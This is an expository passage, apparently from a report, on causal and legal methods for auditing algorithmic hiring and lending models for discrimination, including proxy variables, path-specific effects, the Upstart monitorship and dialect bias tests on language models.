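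Who labels the routes also matters. Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that a lender publish its graph, with every route labelled, before using the model, so that it cannot invent a justification after a complaint. Two experts independently labelled Kareem and Çeliktaş's own graph. Their agreement was 0.81 on which arrows existed and 0.74 on which were permitted, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they settled their differences using regulatory guidance. Publishing in advance guards against excuses, but a lender that labels its own routes can still permit every route it profits from. A regulator, or people from the affected group, should be able to challenge the labels before the audit begins.

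An audit that permits a causal route still has to decide how large an effect to allow along it. Suppose income differences between two groups cause a 5-point gap in their repayment rates but a 15-point gap in a lender's predictions. According to *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, the effect on the prediction along a permitted route should match the effect on the real outcome, so the extra 10 points would need another explanation.

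Thresholds can also exaggerate a difference between groups. If everyone in one group has a 51 percent chance of repaying and everyone in the other has a 49 percent chance, a cut-off at 50 accepts all of the first group and none of the second. An employer who can justify using a test has therefore not necessarily justified the pass mark. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes *weak* business necessity, which permits only the difference in the underlying chances, from *strong* business necessity, which also permits the extra gap that the cut-off creates.

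### Hu's objection

Hu, who with Kohler-Hausmann doubts that a causal model can isolate race at all, has a separate objection to sorting routes. In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), she imagines Jamal, a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at a mostly Black high school, whose application an employer has turned down. A path-specific audit compares him with a white counterpart whose grades have been adjusted for the effects of race. Hu describes three candidates:

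- Greg attends the same school and has the same 3.7 average.
- A second Greg attends the same school and has 3.9, after an adjustment for the gap between Black and white students there.
- A third attends a mostly white school nearby and has 3.82, after an adjustment for the national gap.

All three adjustments rest on real statistics, so we can't tell from the causal facts which Greg is the right one. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises the same difficulty for counterfactual fairness, where someone has to choose which imagined worlds to compare before calculating anything.

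Hu then argues that the method is circular. We label the routes so that an audit's results will agree with our moral judgement, and if they disagree, we change the labels. The moral judgement therefore comes first, and the causal model adds little. She thinks we should start by asking what outcomes a racially just procedure would produce. She grants that causal thinking can inform such judgements, and that drawing a causal diagram might improve public debate.

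*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) offered part of a reply to Hu before she wrote. It defends causal models as a way to make explicit the assumptions behind people's intuitions about fairness. Plečko and Bareinboim add that engineers, lawyers and social scientists need a common language for examining one another's assumptions. Hu could accept both points and still say that the causal model contributes nothing to the moral judgment.

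The stronger reply is that people can agree on the labels without knowing the verdict. Suppose the employer and Q both accept that the marker is forbidden and the postcode is permitted. They still have to run the file to learn whether the marker decided Q's case, and the result (10 points, still rejected) may disappoint Q. Revising a label after seeing a troubling result is not circular either, provided the new label applies to every other applicant, even where the result is unwelcome. Courts revise legal rules in much the same way.

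Choosing among the three Gregs is harder, but the choice does not always matter. If the employer's cut-off was a 3.95 average, all three would have failed, and Jamal's rejection stands whichever Greg he is compared with. If it was 3.8, the first Greg fails and the other two pass, so the finding depends on which Greg the auditor uses, and data cannot settle that. An auditor can test all the plausible counterparts and report which case applies. In the second case, Hu is right that the remaining disagreement is about fairness, and the auditor should refer it to whoever has the authority to settle it.

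## Deciding when a proxy counts as the protected attribute

Suppose the employer responds to a complaint about the hiring model by deleting the 4-point marker. The rule becomes:

score = 3 × postcode + 7 × failed test + 12 × missing licence

reject if score ≥ 10

P now scores 7 and passes. R and S still fail because neither has a licence. Q's flagged postcode and failed test add up to 10, so the model still rejects Q.

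| Test on Q's file | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 10 | Reject |
| Change the group, keep the postcode | 10 | Reject |
| Change the group and let the postcode change with it | 7 | Accept |

The formula does not use group membership, so changing only an applicant's group can no longer change their score, and an all-else-equal audit would show a flip rate of zero however many applicants it covered. But if Q would have had an unflagged postcode as a member of the other group, as assumed earlier, group membership is still a but-for cause of Q's rejection. The auditor has to decide whether the postcode is a neutral fact about Q or a stand-in for Q's group.

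### Why the penalty is there

An employer might flag certain postcodes because members of a protected group live there, which makes postcode a chosen proxy. The best-known example is redlining, in which US businesses denied services to neighbourhoods they considered risky because of the residents' race.

A model can also learn a proxy that nobody chose. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of car insurance. Women tend to drive more safely than men, so a model with no data on sex or driving habits might give part-time workers a lower price. Part-time work predicts fewer claims because more women than men work part time, not because it makes anyone a better driver.

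The postcode might instead be a job-related predictor that happens to correlate with the group. If shifts end after the last bus to the flagged area, people who live there may miss more shifts, whichever group they belong to.

Each of these histories could produce the same 3-point penalty, and re-running the finished rule would not show which one occurred. The table shows how the causal standards apply to Q's rejection.

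| Reason for the penalty | But-for, postcode fixed | But-for, postcode changes | Motivating factor | Path-specific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer wanted to exclude the group | No | Yes | Yes, through the employer's purpose | Yes, the route is forbidden |
| Model learned the postcode as a stand-in for the group | No | Yes | Disputed, since nobody had that purpose | Yes, if the auditor forbids the route |
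| People there miss more late shifts | No | Yes | No | No, if the auditor permits the route |

Neither but-for test distinguishes the three reasons. The NESS test does not either, because in every case the postcode and the failed test together reach 10, and the failed test alone does not.

It is more useful to ask a but-for question about the penalty itself: would it exist if the people at those postcodes belonged to another group? A penalty based on a chosen proxy would disappear, one based on a learned proxy would shrink or disappear, and the penalty for missed shifts would stay. To answer the question, an auditor needs design documents or training data as well as the finished formula.

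### Purpose and pretext in US law

In US employment law, using a neutral variable normally counts as disparate treatment only if someone used it to target a protected group. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old man shortly before he completed the ten years' service he needed to secure his pension. The Supreme Court held that firing someone over years of service is not in itself age discrimination, even though older workers tend to have served longer. It left open whether an employer would be liable for targeting workers close to securing their pensions because it assumed they were older.

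Employers rarely admit to using a proxy to exclude a protected group, so plaintiffs usually argue that the stated reason is a pretext. Suppose an employer says it penalises certain postcodes because people there would struggle to commute for late shifts. An auditor can check whether those postcodes are the ones without night buses and whether the penalty also applies to daytime jobs. If the postcodes match the group's neighbourhoods more closely than they match the areas without night buses, that would suggest the employer chose them as a proxy for the group.

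Learned proxies are harder to challenge. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, reports that the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz class intentional proxy discrimination as disparate treatment and unintentional proxy discrimination as disparate impact. A plaintiff who claims disparate impact faces the business-necessity defence, which several scholars think an accurate model would usually satisfy. Grimmelmann and Westreich would also require the employer to explain why its model predicts job performance. Without that explanation, they think a court should assume that the model uses race indirectly. They also warn that a test based on what the employer knew would discourage employers from examining their models.

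Lending law appears stricter. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), using a "close proxy" for a protected attribute in a credit model is generally disparate treatment, and a plaintiff need not prove hostility to the group. Courts and agencies have not clearly defined "close proxy", but lawyers often take it to mean a variable that is predictive solely or largely because it correlates with the attribute. That definition would cover a learned proxy, but not a postcode that predicts missed shifts equally well in both groups.

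### Exact matches in UK and EU law

UK and EU courts also look at how closely a criterion matches the protected attribute. If the match is close enough, using the criterion is direct discrimination, whatever the employer intended. Weerts and colleagues discuss the main cases:

| Case | Criterion | Attribute | Direct discrimination? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *James v Eastleigh* (UK, 1990) | State pension age, different for men and women | Sex | Yes |
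| *Dekker* (EU, 1990) | Pregnancy | Sex | Yes |
| *Maruko* (EU, 2008) | Marriage, where same-sex couples could not marry | Sexual orientation | It can be |
| *Jyske Finans* (EU, 2017) | Country of birth | Ethnic origin | No |
| *WABE* (EU, 2021) | Wearing any visible sign of belief at work | Religion or belief | No |
| *WABE* (EU, 2021) | Wearing a large, conspicuous sign of belief | Religion or belief | It can be |

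British courts require an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the attribute. It doesn't have to disadvantage everyone with the attribute. In *James*, the only people disadvantaged were men aged 60 to 64, whom the pool charged while letting women of that age swim free. Q's postcode would fail this test if anyone from the other group lived there.

The EU court's approach is somewhat broader. A large sign can express a political view, so a ban on wearing large signs does not affect only religious people. The court still thought the ban could be direct discrimination, because some religions require conspicuous clothing such as a head covering.

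Weerts and colleagues suggest that the cases share a but-for question, which is whether the criterion would have applied to this person without the protected attribute. For example, a woman would not be pregnant but for her sex. They conclude that courts require a deterministic link between the criterion and the attribute, although no court has described the requirement in those terms.

The suggestion works less well for Q. Q passes the but-for question, even though many people from the other group may live at flagged postcodes. If passing were enough, many effects of segregation would become direct discrimination, and indirect discrimination would cover much less. An auditor should therefore check the link between the criterion and the protected attribute for everyone the criterion disadvantages, not just for the person complaining.

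Weerts and colleagues also warn against relying on but-for causation alone. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed a woman after their relationship ended. She argued that she would have kept her job but for being a woman, but the tribunal found that the reason was the end of the relationship.

Two fields that are harmless separately can together match a protected attribute exactly. Suppose a boys' school began admitting girls in a particular year. Having attended the school does not reveal a person's sex, but having attended it and being above a certain age does. It is unclear how complicated a combination the courts would accept as equivalent to the protected attribute.

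Using a proxy that exactly matches the protected attribute is direct discrimination, which an employer or insurer usually cannot justify. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU court ruled that insurers could not set different premiums for men and women, even though sex helps predict claims. In *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) write that deleting the protected attribute does not protect a UK firm if its model still uses an exact proxy. But UK law does not generally forbid a model from using the attribute if nobody is treated worse as a result. There is no UK legal guidance on how to apply that principle to automated decisions.

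### Postcodes in Illinois and proxies in California

In Illinois, an employer violates civil rights if it uses "zip codes as a proxy for protected classes" in decisions such as hiring and promotion, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773*. The official summary mentions definitions of artificial intelligence and generative AI, but not of "proxy". The phrase "as a proxy" suggests that an employer may still use zip codes for some purposes, perhaps to estimate travel times. It could also cover a proxy that a model learned without anyone intending it, but this is unclear from the summary.

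California's employment regulations define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with" a protected category, as quoted in Mondaq's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1 2025*. Under this definition, even a postcode that predicts missed shifts is a proxy if it correlates closely with a protected category. But correlation alone does not break the rule. According to CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1*, the regulations forbid automated systems and selection criteria, including proxies, only if they discriminate.

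The California regulations also require employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Those records could help an auditor find out why a model uses a variable.

### Three formal definitions

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define proxy discrimination by changing the proxy instead of the protected attribute. It is easier to imagine assigning an applicant a different postcode than a different race. In their account, a proxy is any variable affected by the protected attribute that we choose to label as one. If M is the postcode, with 1 for flagged and 0 for unflagged, a score has no proxy discrimination when

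P(score | do(M = 1)) = P(score | do(M = 0))

Q's score falls from 10 to 7 when the postcode changes, so the rule violates this condition. Deleting the postcode from the rule would fix this, because we assumed that postcodes do not affect test results or licences.

If they do, deletion is not enough. Let A be group membership and T the points an applicant receives for test performance, and suppose

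T = aA + bM + other causes

score = wM + T

Setting the postcode to a value m and substituting gives

score = (w + b)m + aA + other causes

The postcode has no overall effect only if w = −b. If worse schools in flagged areas add 2 points to the test penalty, the rule must subtract 2 points from everyone who lives there. To avoid discriminating by postcode, the model must therefore use the postcode as an input. The term aA remains because this definition permits effects of group membership that do not pass through the proxy.

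In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues look inside the program for a calculation that meets two conditions. Its result must be strongly associated with the protected attribute, and changing that result must be able to change the decision. For the first condition, the result and the attribute must each predict the other. With enough fields, a person's whole record will predict race, so a test that only required the result to predict the attribute would flag most models.

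A bank might lend only in certain suburbs, some mostly white and some mostly Black. Postcodes in the city predict race, but whether an applicant lives in one of the chosen suburbs does not. Datta and colleagues would therefore find no proxy use in the bank's decisions.

Their definition can also catch a proxy that leaves no gap between groups. In a version of one of their examples, half of each racial group wants to borrow. A bank offers loans to applicants from white postcodes who want them and to applicants from Black postcodes who don't. Both groups receive offers at a rate of 50 percent, but the Black applicants who want loans get none. An audit of approval rates would miss this, but an auditor who can read the program would find a step that separates white postcodes from Black ones.

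Datta and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether a particular use is acceptable. They note that US law does not treat a voluntary attribute such as hairstyle as a proxy, even when it correlates highly with race.

Tschantz compares these definitions and others without choosing one. He objects to Kilbertus and colleagues' requirement that the protected attribute cause the proxy. For example, an employer who wanted to avoid workers with high medical costs could ask applicants to gather shopping carts. Willingness to do so predicts lower costs because both depend on good health, and neither causes the other.

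A definition that counts a feature as a proxy whenever it is associated with the protected attribute and influences the model's output can also include too much. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant is associated with race, and a doctor's model for predicting sickle-cell anaemia would rely on it heavily. It would be odd to call the test a proxy for race, since it is much more closely connected with the disease.

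Tschantz therefore also asks whether the model uses the variable *because* it predicts group membership. This separates a learned proxy from a job-related predictor. The definitions by Kilbertus and Datta require a human judgement to separate the two. Tschantz admits that researchers have not yet defined this "because" precisely, so an auditor has to rely on imperfect tests.

### How well the variable predicts the group

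An auditor can begin by trying to guess group membership from the variable. Suppose 75 of 100 past employees from the protected group live at flagged postcodes, and 25 of 100 from the other group do. Guessing from the postcode would be right 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

A variable can have a low overall association with a protected attribute even when some of its values predict that attribute almost perfectly. Weerts and colleagues tested a standard set of US census records using mutual information, scaled from 0 for unrelated variables to 1 for interchangeable ones. A person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.271 as a predictor of sex, although 19,715 of the 19,716 people recorded as "husband" were men and 2,328 of the 2,331 recorded as "wife" were women. The score was low because other values, such as "own child", predict sex poorly.

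The same data show the opposite danger of mistaking a chance match for a real link. Everyone born in Laos was recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but the data included only 23 such people. An auditor who searches many variables and subgroups will find some matches by chance. Weerts and colleagues would also want a causal explanation for the link before calling birthplace inseparable from race.

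An auditor can look for combinations of fields that predict group membership by training a model on all the fields. This model should be at least as flexible as the one under audit, or it may miss patterns that the audited model can use. The auditor should also test for proxies in the population where the audited model is used. Tschantz imagines a variable that has no correlation with race across Georgia but a strong one in Atlanta, where employers use the hiring tool most.

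### Testing Upstart's lending model

Upstart is a US company whose AI model assesses applicants for consumer loans, partly from information about their education. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns, and in 2020 they and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax tested an earlier version of the model for close proxies.

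It first trained simpler models to predict borrowers' attributes from Upstart's variables. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Attribute | Guessing from group sizes | Best model using Upstart's variables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
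| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The monitor judged the improvements in predicting race and sex too small to matter, though no legal threshold exists. The race labels were estimates, which could have hidden part of any relationship between the variables and race. The improvement for age was large, and some individual variables strongly predicted it.

In its third report (2022), Relman Colfax tested whether those variables predicted loan performance *within* each age group. It trained Upstart's model with and without the variables, separately on borrowers under 62 and on borrowers aged 62 or over. Removing the variables had a small but statistically significant effect in at least one age group, which would not be expected if they helped only by separating older from younger borrowers.

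The monitor reasonably concluded that the variables were not functioning *solely* as proxies for being 62 or over. But a variable is also a close proxy if its predictive value comes *largely* from its correlation with the protected attribute, and the test cannot measure how much of the value comes from that correlation. Dividing borrowers at 62 also leaves large age differences within each group, so one of the variables, the year of a person's most recent degree, can still help distinguish a 25-year-old from a 60-year-old.

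Upstart already limited some variables to reduce their connection with age, for example by treating every value above a cut-off as the same. The monitor recommended stricter limits for graduation year. US credit law also has special rules for age that allow a lender to favour older applicants, so even a pure proxy for age could be lawful if it helped them.

Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found no quantitative evidence of close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, but noted that the tests could not rule out proxies that the model forms by combining variables internally.

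### When the postcode's weight falls from 3 to 1

To estimate how much of a variable's weight reflects the group, an auditor can retrain the model with group membership included. Suppose the employer's 3-point postcode weight came from a linear model of past employees' performance. The auditor adds the group marker and trains the same kind of model on the same records. The marker receives 4 points, and the postcode's weight falls to 1.

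In a linear model, the two postcode weights are related as follows:

weight without marker = weight with marker + marker's weight × difference in group share

3 = 1 + 4 × 0.5

Members of the protected group make up 75 percent of employees at flagged postcodes and 25 percent at unflagged ones, so the difference in group share is 0.5. This simple calculation works only if the other inputs are unrelated to group and postcode. Otherwise, the auditor has to adjust the difference for those inputs.

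Two of the postcode's three points therefore reflected group membership. The other point reflected a difference between postcodes within each group, perhaps because of the buses. This postcode could pass the monitor's within-group test even though most of its weight came from group membership.

The proxy part also decides Q's case:

| Version of the rule | Starting points | Group | Postcode | Failed test | Total |
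| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained without the marker | 0 | None | 3 | 7 | 10, reject |
| Trained with the marker | −1 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 11, reject |
| Trained with the marker, then using its average for everyone | −1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 9, accept |

The starting points change to offset the average of 1 point that the marker adds at unflagged postcodes. In the last row, everyone is given the marker's average value of 0.5, so group membership no longer affects the score and the postcode contributes only its own point.

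The formula also shows why deleting a protected attribute before training can increase the weight a model gives its proxies. If the original rule, with 4 points for the marker and 3 for the postcode, had been learned from these records, retraining without the marker would have raised the postcode's weight to 5.

The two-thirds estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The group labels are accurate. If they contain random errors, the postcode will usually keep some of the group's effect, and the test will understate the proxy part.
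- The records include every important variable connected with both group and performance. If they leave out childcare duties, for instance, the marker may receive points that really reflect childcare.
- The performance measure is fair. If supervisors underrated everyone from the flagged area, that bias could account for the remaining point.
- The weights are stable. An auditor should train both versions on many random samples of the records and report how much the weights vary.

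The test's result also depends on the training method. Tschantz gives the example of two inputs that predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, a method that discourages large weights, gives either input a weight of 1 when used alone, but gives each 0.5 when they are used together. The test would make either input look like a partial proxy for the other, depending on which one the auditor started with. With lasso regression, a related method that can remove inputs, the weights may change unpredictably.

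A fall in weight is good evidence of a learned proxy only when the auditor can also plausibly explain why the group, rather than some other difference, accounts for the fall.

### Surnames and dialect in language models

A language model has no separate weight for postcode that an auditor can inspect, so the auditor has to change the possible proxy and compare the model's answers. Knowing that the model can infer a group from a signal is not enough to show that the inference affects its answers.

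*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether models that associate surnames with social status also favour high-status surnames in decisions. It used Chilean surnames, some associated with the country's elite. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, divided 100 points between possible social backgrounds for each surname. Gemini gave high-status backgrounds 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. But when the models evaluated otherwise identical applicants for jobs, university places and similar opportunities, the surnames made almost no difference. Five models had effects within a limit set in advance, and none showed a clear, sizeable preference for elite names.

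Across the eight models, the strength of the association did not reliably predict the size of the effect on decisions. Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, but the results are good evidence that a model can have a strong association that barely affects its decisions.

The best-known evidence of a harmful proxy in language models concerns dialect. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4 with texts in African American English and Standard American English, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes or sentence them to death. When asked directly about Black people, the more recent models gave much more positive descriptions. An audit that changed only an explicit race label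 could have missed this bias.

Those models are now old, and evidence about their successors is mixed. Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect still changed at least one model's answers in 2026, but they did not repeat Hofmann's questions about jobs and criminal sentences, so their study does not show whether newer models still make those harsher judgements.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tested the related idea that models avoid bias when a prompt states a person's group but show it when only a name signals the group. Across 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, whether the prompt stated the patient's identity or only implied it with a name. That is reassuring about names in this medical task, but dialect is present in every sentence a person writes and could affect a model differently.

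An auditor can test the effect of dialect by submitting answers that state the same facts in both dialects. If the job involves formal writing, the employer may reasonably assess the applicant's command of standard English, but this need would not justify a lower score for the same technical skills.

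## Checking what a causal result proves in law

Applicant P passes when an auditor removes the 4-point group marker, so P's group membership caused the rejection in the sense computer scientists use. A US court would need to settle more questions before finding that the employer broke the law. These might include whether anyone at the company knew about the marker and whether the software or a recruiter made the decision.

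*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, by Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, compares how machine learning and law use causation. Machine-learning researchers want to know how one variable affects another, while courts decide whether someone is responsible for a harm. Both use counterfactuals, so it is easy to mistake a result in one field for a finding in the other.

### One applicant and the average applicant

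Most causal estimates describe a population. Carey and Wu present a general measure in which the researcher chooses which causal routes to include and which facts about a person to take as known. If no facts are taken as known, the measure is an average over everyone. Even when the researcher includes a person's group and all their other recorded features, it describes people who share that record.

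In the invented hiring model, removing the marker reverses one rejection in four. That figure alone gives each applicant a 25 percent chance of having been rejected because of the marker, too low for any of them to win under a more-likely-than-not standard. Yet P's own file shows that the marker decided P's case. If three of the four applicants had been like P, the figure would have been 75 percent, and we would have wrongly concluded that R probably had a claim too.

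Even the most detailed estimate may not describe the person in court. Suppose an auditor finds that 60 percent of people with Q's record would have had an unflagged postcode if they had belonged to the other group. That is more than half, but it doesn't show where Q would have lived, and American courts have often been reluctant to base liability on a percentage alone.

Population figures are more useful when the claim is about a group. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court let the government use statistics, together with individual accounts, to prove that discrimination was a company's regular practice. Once the government had proved this, the company had to show that it had rejected individual applicants for lawful reasons. An average effect from a paired test could support such a case if the test's applicants resembled the employer's real ones.

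### Starting at birth or at the decision

Xiang's *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* contrasts two questions about a woman a company did not hire. Would the company have hired her if it had perceived her to be a man? Would it have hired her if she had been born male? The second is much harder to answer, because a man with her talents might have studied something else or never gone to college. It also covers every bias she met before she applied, whereas the first isolates the company's own bias.

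Courts hearing a disparate-treatment claim usually ask the first question. Many causal graphs fit the second instead, because they put the protected attribute at the start and let everything it affects change with it. For Q, that includes the postcode, which stays the same in the first comparison.

For disparate impact, starting at birth can lead an auditor to miss a valid claim. Binkyte and colleagues simulated a hiring process with political affiliation as the sensitive attribute. The employer hired 28.9 percent of liberals and 37.3 percent of conservatives. But being liberal raised the chance of being hired by about 2.7 percentage points overall, because liberals did more community service, which the employer rewarded. The gap in hiring rates came largely from socioeconomic status, which affected both people's politics and their chances of being hired.

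Binkyte and colleagues call that part of the gap spurious and would not count it as discrimination. Excluding it is reasonable for disparate treatment, but not for disparate impact. If politics were a protected attribute and the employer screened applicants by socioeconomic status, a plaintiff would have to show that this screen caused the gap. It wouldn't matter whether politics affected status or the reverse. An auditor who reported only the 2.7-point advantage could clear an employer whose screening rule was unlawful.

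*Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court case that established disparate impact, shows why. Duke Power required a high school diploma for its better jobs. Census figures showed that 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. Segregated schools, which the company didn't run, had contributed to that difference. Duke Power still lost, because it had not shown that the diploma was related to performance in those jobs. In UK law also, according to Sargeant and Magnusson, a claimant alleging indirect discrimination does not have to prove why a rule disadvantages the group.

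### Dependence and intent

Re-running a file with one input changed shows whether the decision depends on that input, but not why anyone chose to use it. In *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, Nachbar argues that virtually every US discrimination law requires an inquiry into purpose. He includes disparate impact law because a gap between groups only starts the case, and the outcome then depends on the employer's reasons for the practice.

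Xiang illustrates this difficulty with a hiring model that learns from past performance reviews and favours applicants with computer science degrees, most of whom are men. The model rejects a woman with an economics degree. The employer can point to her low score as a lawful reason, and she will struggle to show that this is a pretext, because the score really was low. An auditor might establish that she would have chosen a different degree if she were a man, but that would not be evidence that anyone at the company wanted to hire fewer women.

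The difference between dependence and intent matters least when a model has an explicit marker. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a policy that openly treats women differently is disparate treatment even if the employer has no ill will. An employer that knew its formula penalised P's group would be in much the same position. If the employer had bought the software without ever seeing the formula, P would probably need evidence about what the vendor knew.

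### When a route counts as business necessity

Under Title VII, once a plaintiff has shown a disparate impact, the employer has to prove business necessity as a defence. Path-specific methods instead build the justification into the measurement. Yu and colleagues, for example, describe PopResume's path through education and experience as legally permissible "business necessity", and its path through name and address as impermissible "redlining".

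PopResume is right that the law distinguishes a gap that comes from job requirements from one that does not. In *Griggs*, however, the diploma rule produced a gap through education, and the Supreme Court struck the rule down. Whether a qualification is necessary depends on the job, but PopResume gives education the same label for nurses and construction labourers.

The redlining label is also too simple, because an address can matter for lawful reasons, such as when a nurse needs a licence from the state where the hospital is. An unexplained effect through addresses might support a disparate-impact claim, but the plaintiff would still have to prove the claim, and the employer could try to justify the effect.

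The labels are least reliable when a model treats equivalent qualifications differently. For example, a model might give a lower score to a degree from a historically Black university because the degree suggests that the applicant is Black. PopResume would place this effect on the permitted route because it operates through education. Yet Title VII expressly bars business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination.

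An auditor can still use Yu and colleagues' measure by interpreting the effect through qualifications only as the part of the gap that the employer would have to justify. Evidence about the job then determines whether the employer can justify it.

### Broken chains in criminal law

Carey and Wu claim more broadly that the legal idea of causation "closely aligns" with path-specific effects. In their example from criminal law, an attacker puts someone in hospital with injuries that are not life-threatening, and gross medical malpractice then kills the victim. The attack is still a but-for cause of the death, because the victim would not otherwise have been in hospital. But a court would probably convict the attacker of assault instead of homicide, because the malpractice broke the chain of responsibility. Carey and Wu compare this to counting an effect along some causal routes but not others.

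The comparison has some support in employment law. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors who resented an employee's military service made complaints that led another manager to fire him. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable if the supervisors intended to get him fired and their actions were a proximate cause of the firing, a cause close enough for legal responsibility. A biased supervisor's rating could affect a promotion model in the same way. An auditor could trace how the employee's sex affects the model's score through the rating, and replace the rating to see whether the decision changes.

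A court that finds the chain of causation broken has decided that the person behind the first event should not be responsible for the result, usually after considering what was foreseeable. This does not mean the first event had no effect. A path-specific method measures only the causal routes that someone has decided beforehand should count. If an auditor permits the route through the supervisor's rating, the forbidden effect could be zero even though the employee lost the promotion because of that rating.

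Carey and Wu say that discrimination law differs from criminal law because it prohibits decisions made "because of" a protected attribute. Courts usually apply that phrase without dividing an effect into routes. A path-specific result is therefore evidence about how an attribute affected a decision, but finding no effect along the forbidden routes does not rule out legal causation.

### What would have happened without the algorithm

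Binkyte and colleagues propose replacing the usual question with one about the technology. Instead of changing the applicant's protected attribute, a court would consider whether the result would have been the same if the organisation had not used an algorithm. To measure this, they calculate:

difference = attribute's total effect on the model's predictions − attribute's total effect on past human decisions

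If the two effects match, the model has reproduced the old disparity. Binkyte and colleagues call a larger model effect in the same direction amplification, and a smaller one mitigation. In their simulation, being liberal raised the chance of being hired by 2.65 percentage points under human decisions. A model that relied mainly on where people lived reversed this effect, lowering the chance by 8.42 points. A model that emphasised community service raised it by 8.11 points, which counts as amplification, although Binkyte and colleagues describe this model as the fairer one.

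Comparing a tool's decisions with human decisions about similar applicants would help an agency decide whether to keep the tool, and it does not require access to the model's code. It could also help identify which practice caused a disparity. Connecticut's law, for instance, covers only technology that meaningfully alters an employment decision. But the auditor needs records of the human decisions, and an employer that has used software for years may not have any.

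The test is a poor substitute for a but-for test of the protected attribute. Suppose recruiters used to reject 10 extra people in every 100 from a group because of their membership, and the model rejects 5 extra. Under the test, this counts as mitigation, but those five people were still rejected because of their group. And if a prejudiced recruiter would have rejected an applicant anyway, the algorithm was not a but-for cause of the rejection, but the applicant's group membership was.

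Binkyte and colleagues say courts are already moving towards this question, and cite criminal cases such as *State v. Loomis* (2016) and *State v. Pickett* (2021). Neither case is good evidence of a change in discrimination law. In *Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge who had seen a defendant's computerised risk score said the sentence would have been the same without it. That resembles Binkyte and colleagues' test, but the appeal was about due process. In *Pickett*, a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence access to the source code of DNA-matching software. Binkyte and colleagues wrongly report that the court relied on general expert opinion because examining the system would have taken up to eight and a half years.

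### Correcting a model that learned from biased decisions

If an audit finds bias, the organisation will probably want to fix the model. Many technical methods do this by using the protected attribute, which creates another legal problem. Xiang argues that causal methods can reconcile these corrections with US law.

She imagines a company whose managers promoted women less often than men with the same reviews, qualifications and experience. The company first models how managers decided which men to promote. It then applies that model to the women's records to estimate which women the managers would have promoted under the same standards, and trains a new promotion model on the corrected records.

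Xiang distinguishes this from methods that make outcomes or error rates equal across groups, which courts might treat as racial balancing or a quota. Her method removes the effect of sex on past decisions, which fits a law that defines discrimination as acting "because of" sex. It does not aim for a particular number of promotions. It also rests on specific assumptions that a court can examine, such as whether reviews meant the same thing for men and women. If managers had also underrated women in those reviews, the correction would preserve that bias.

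Xiang is less optimistic about methods that sort causal routes into acceptable and unacceptable ones. She expects courts to be sceptical of developers who do this sorting, because which causal relationships are illegal is a legal question.

The main obstacle is that the correction might itself be disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidates would have been promoted. White and Hispanic firefighters who would have been promoted sued and won. The Supreme Court held that the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable for disparate impact if it had used the results. The city would have needed strong evidence, beyond the gap between groups, that the exam was not job-related or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative that excluded fewer people.

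Xiang reads *Ricci* narrowly. The firefighters had spent months and considerable money preparing for the exam, whereas people rarely make such an effort to supply training data. The Court also accepted that the city had considered race when it chose a balanced panel of assessors. She concludes that developers may still be able to correct a model after training or using it, but that it is hard to predict how courts would respond.

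Nachbar distinguishes rejecting an old model from adopting a new one. Rejecting a model affects everyone, and applicants normally have no right to be scored by it, so an employer can usually drop it because of its results. Adopting a replacement designed to produce a particular racial balance is much riskier, even if the new model does not use race. An employer may hope for a more balanced outcome, but should choose the replacement for how well it serves the job. Nachbar sees little problem with choosing training data free from past discrimination. The law professor Pauline Kim would give employers more freedom. She argues that they may audit a model and change it for future applicants to remove the bias they find.

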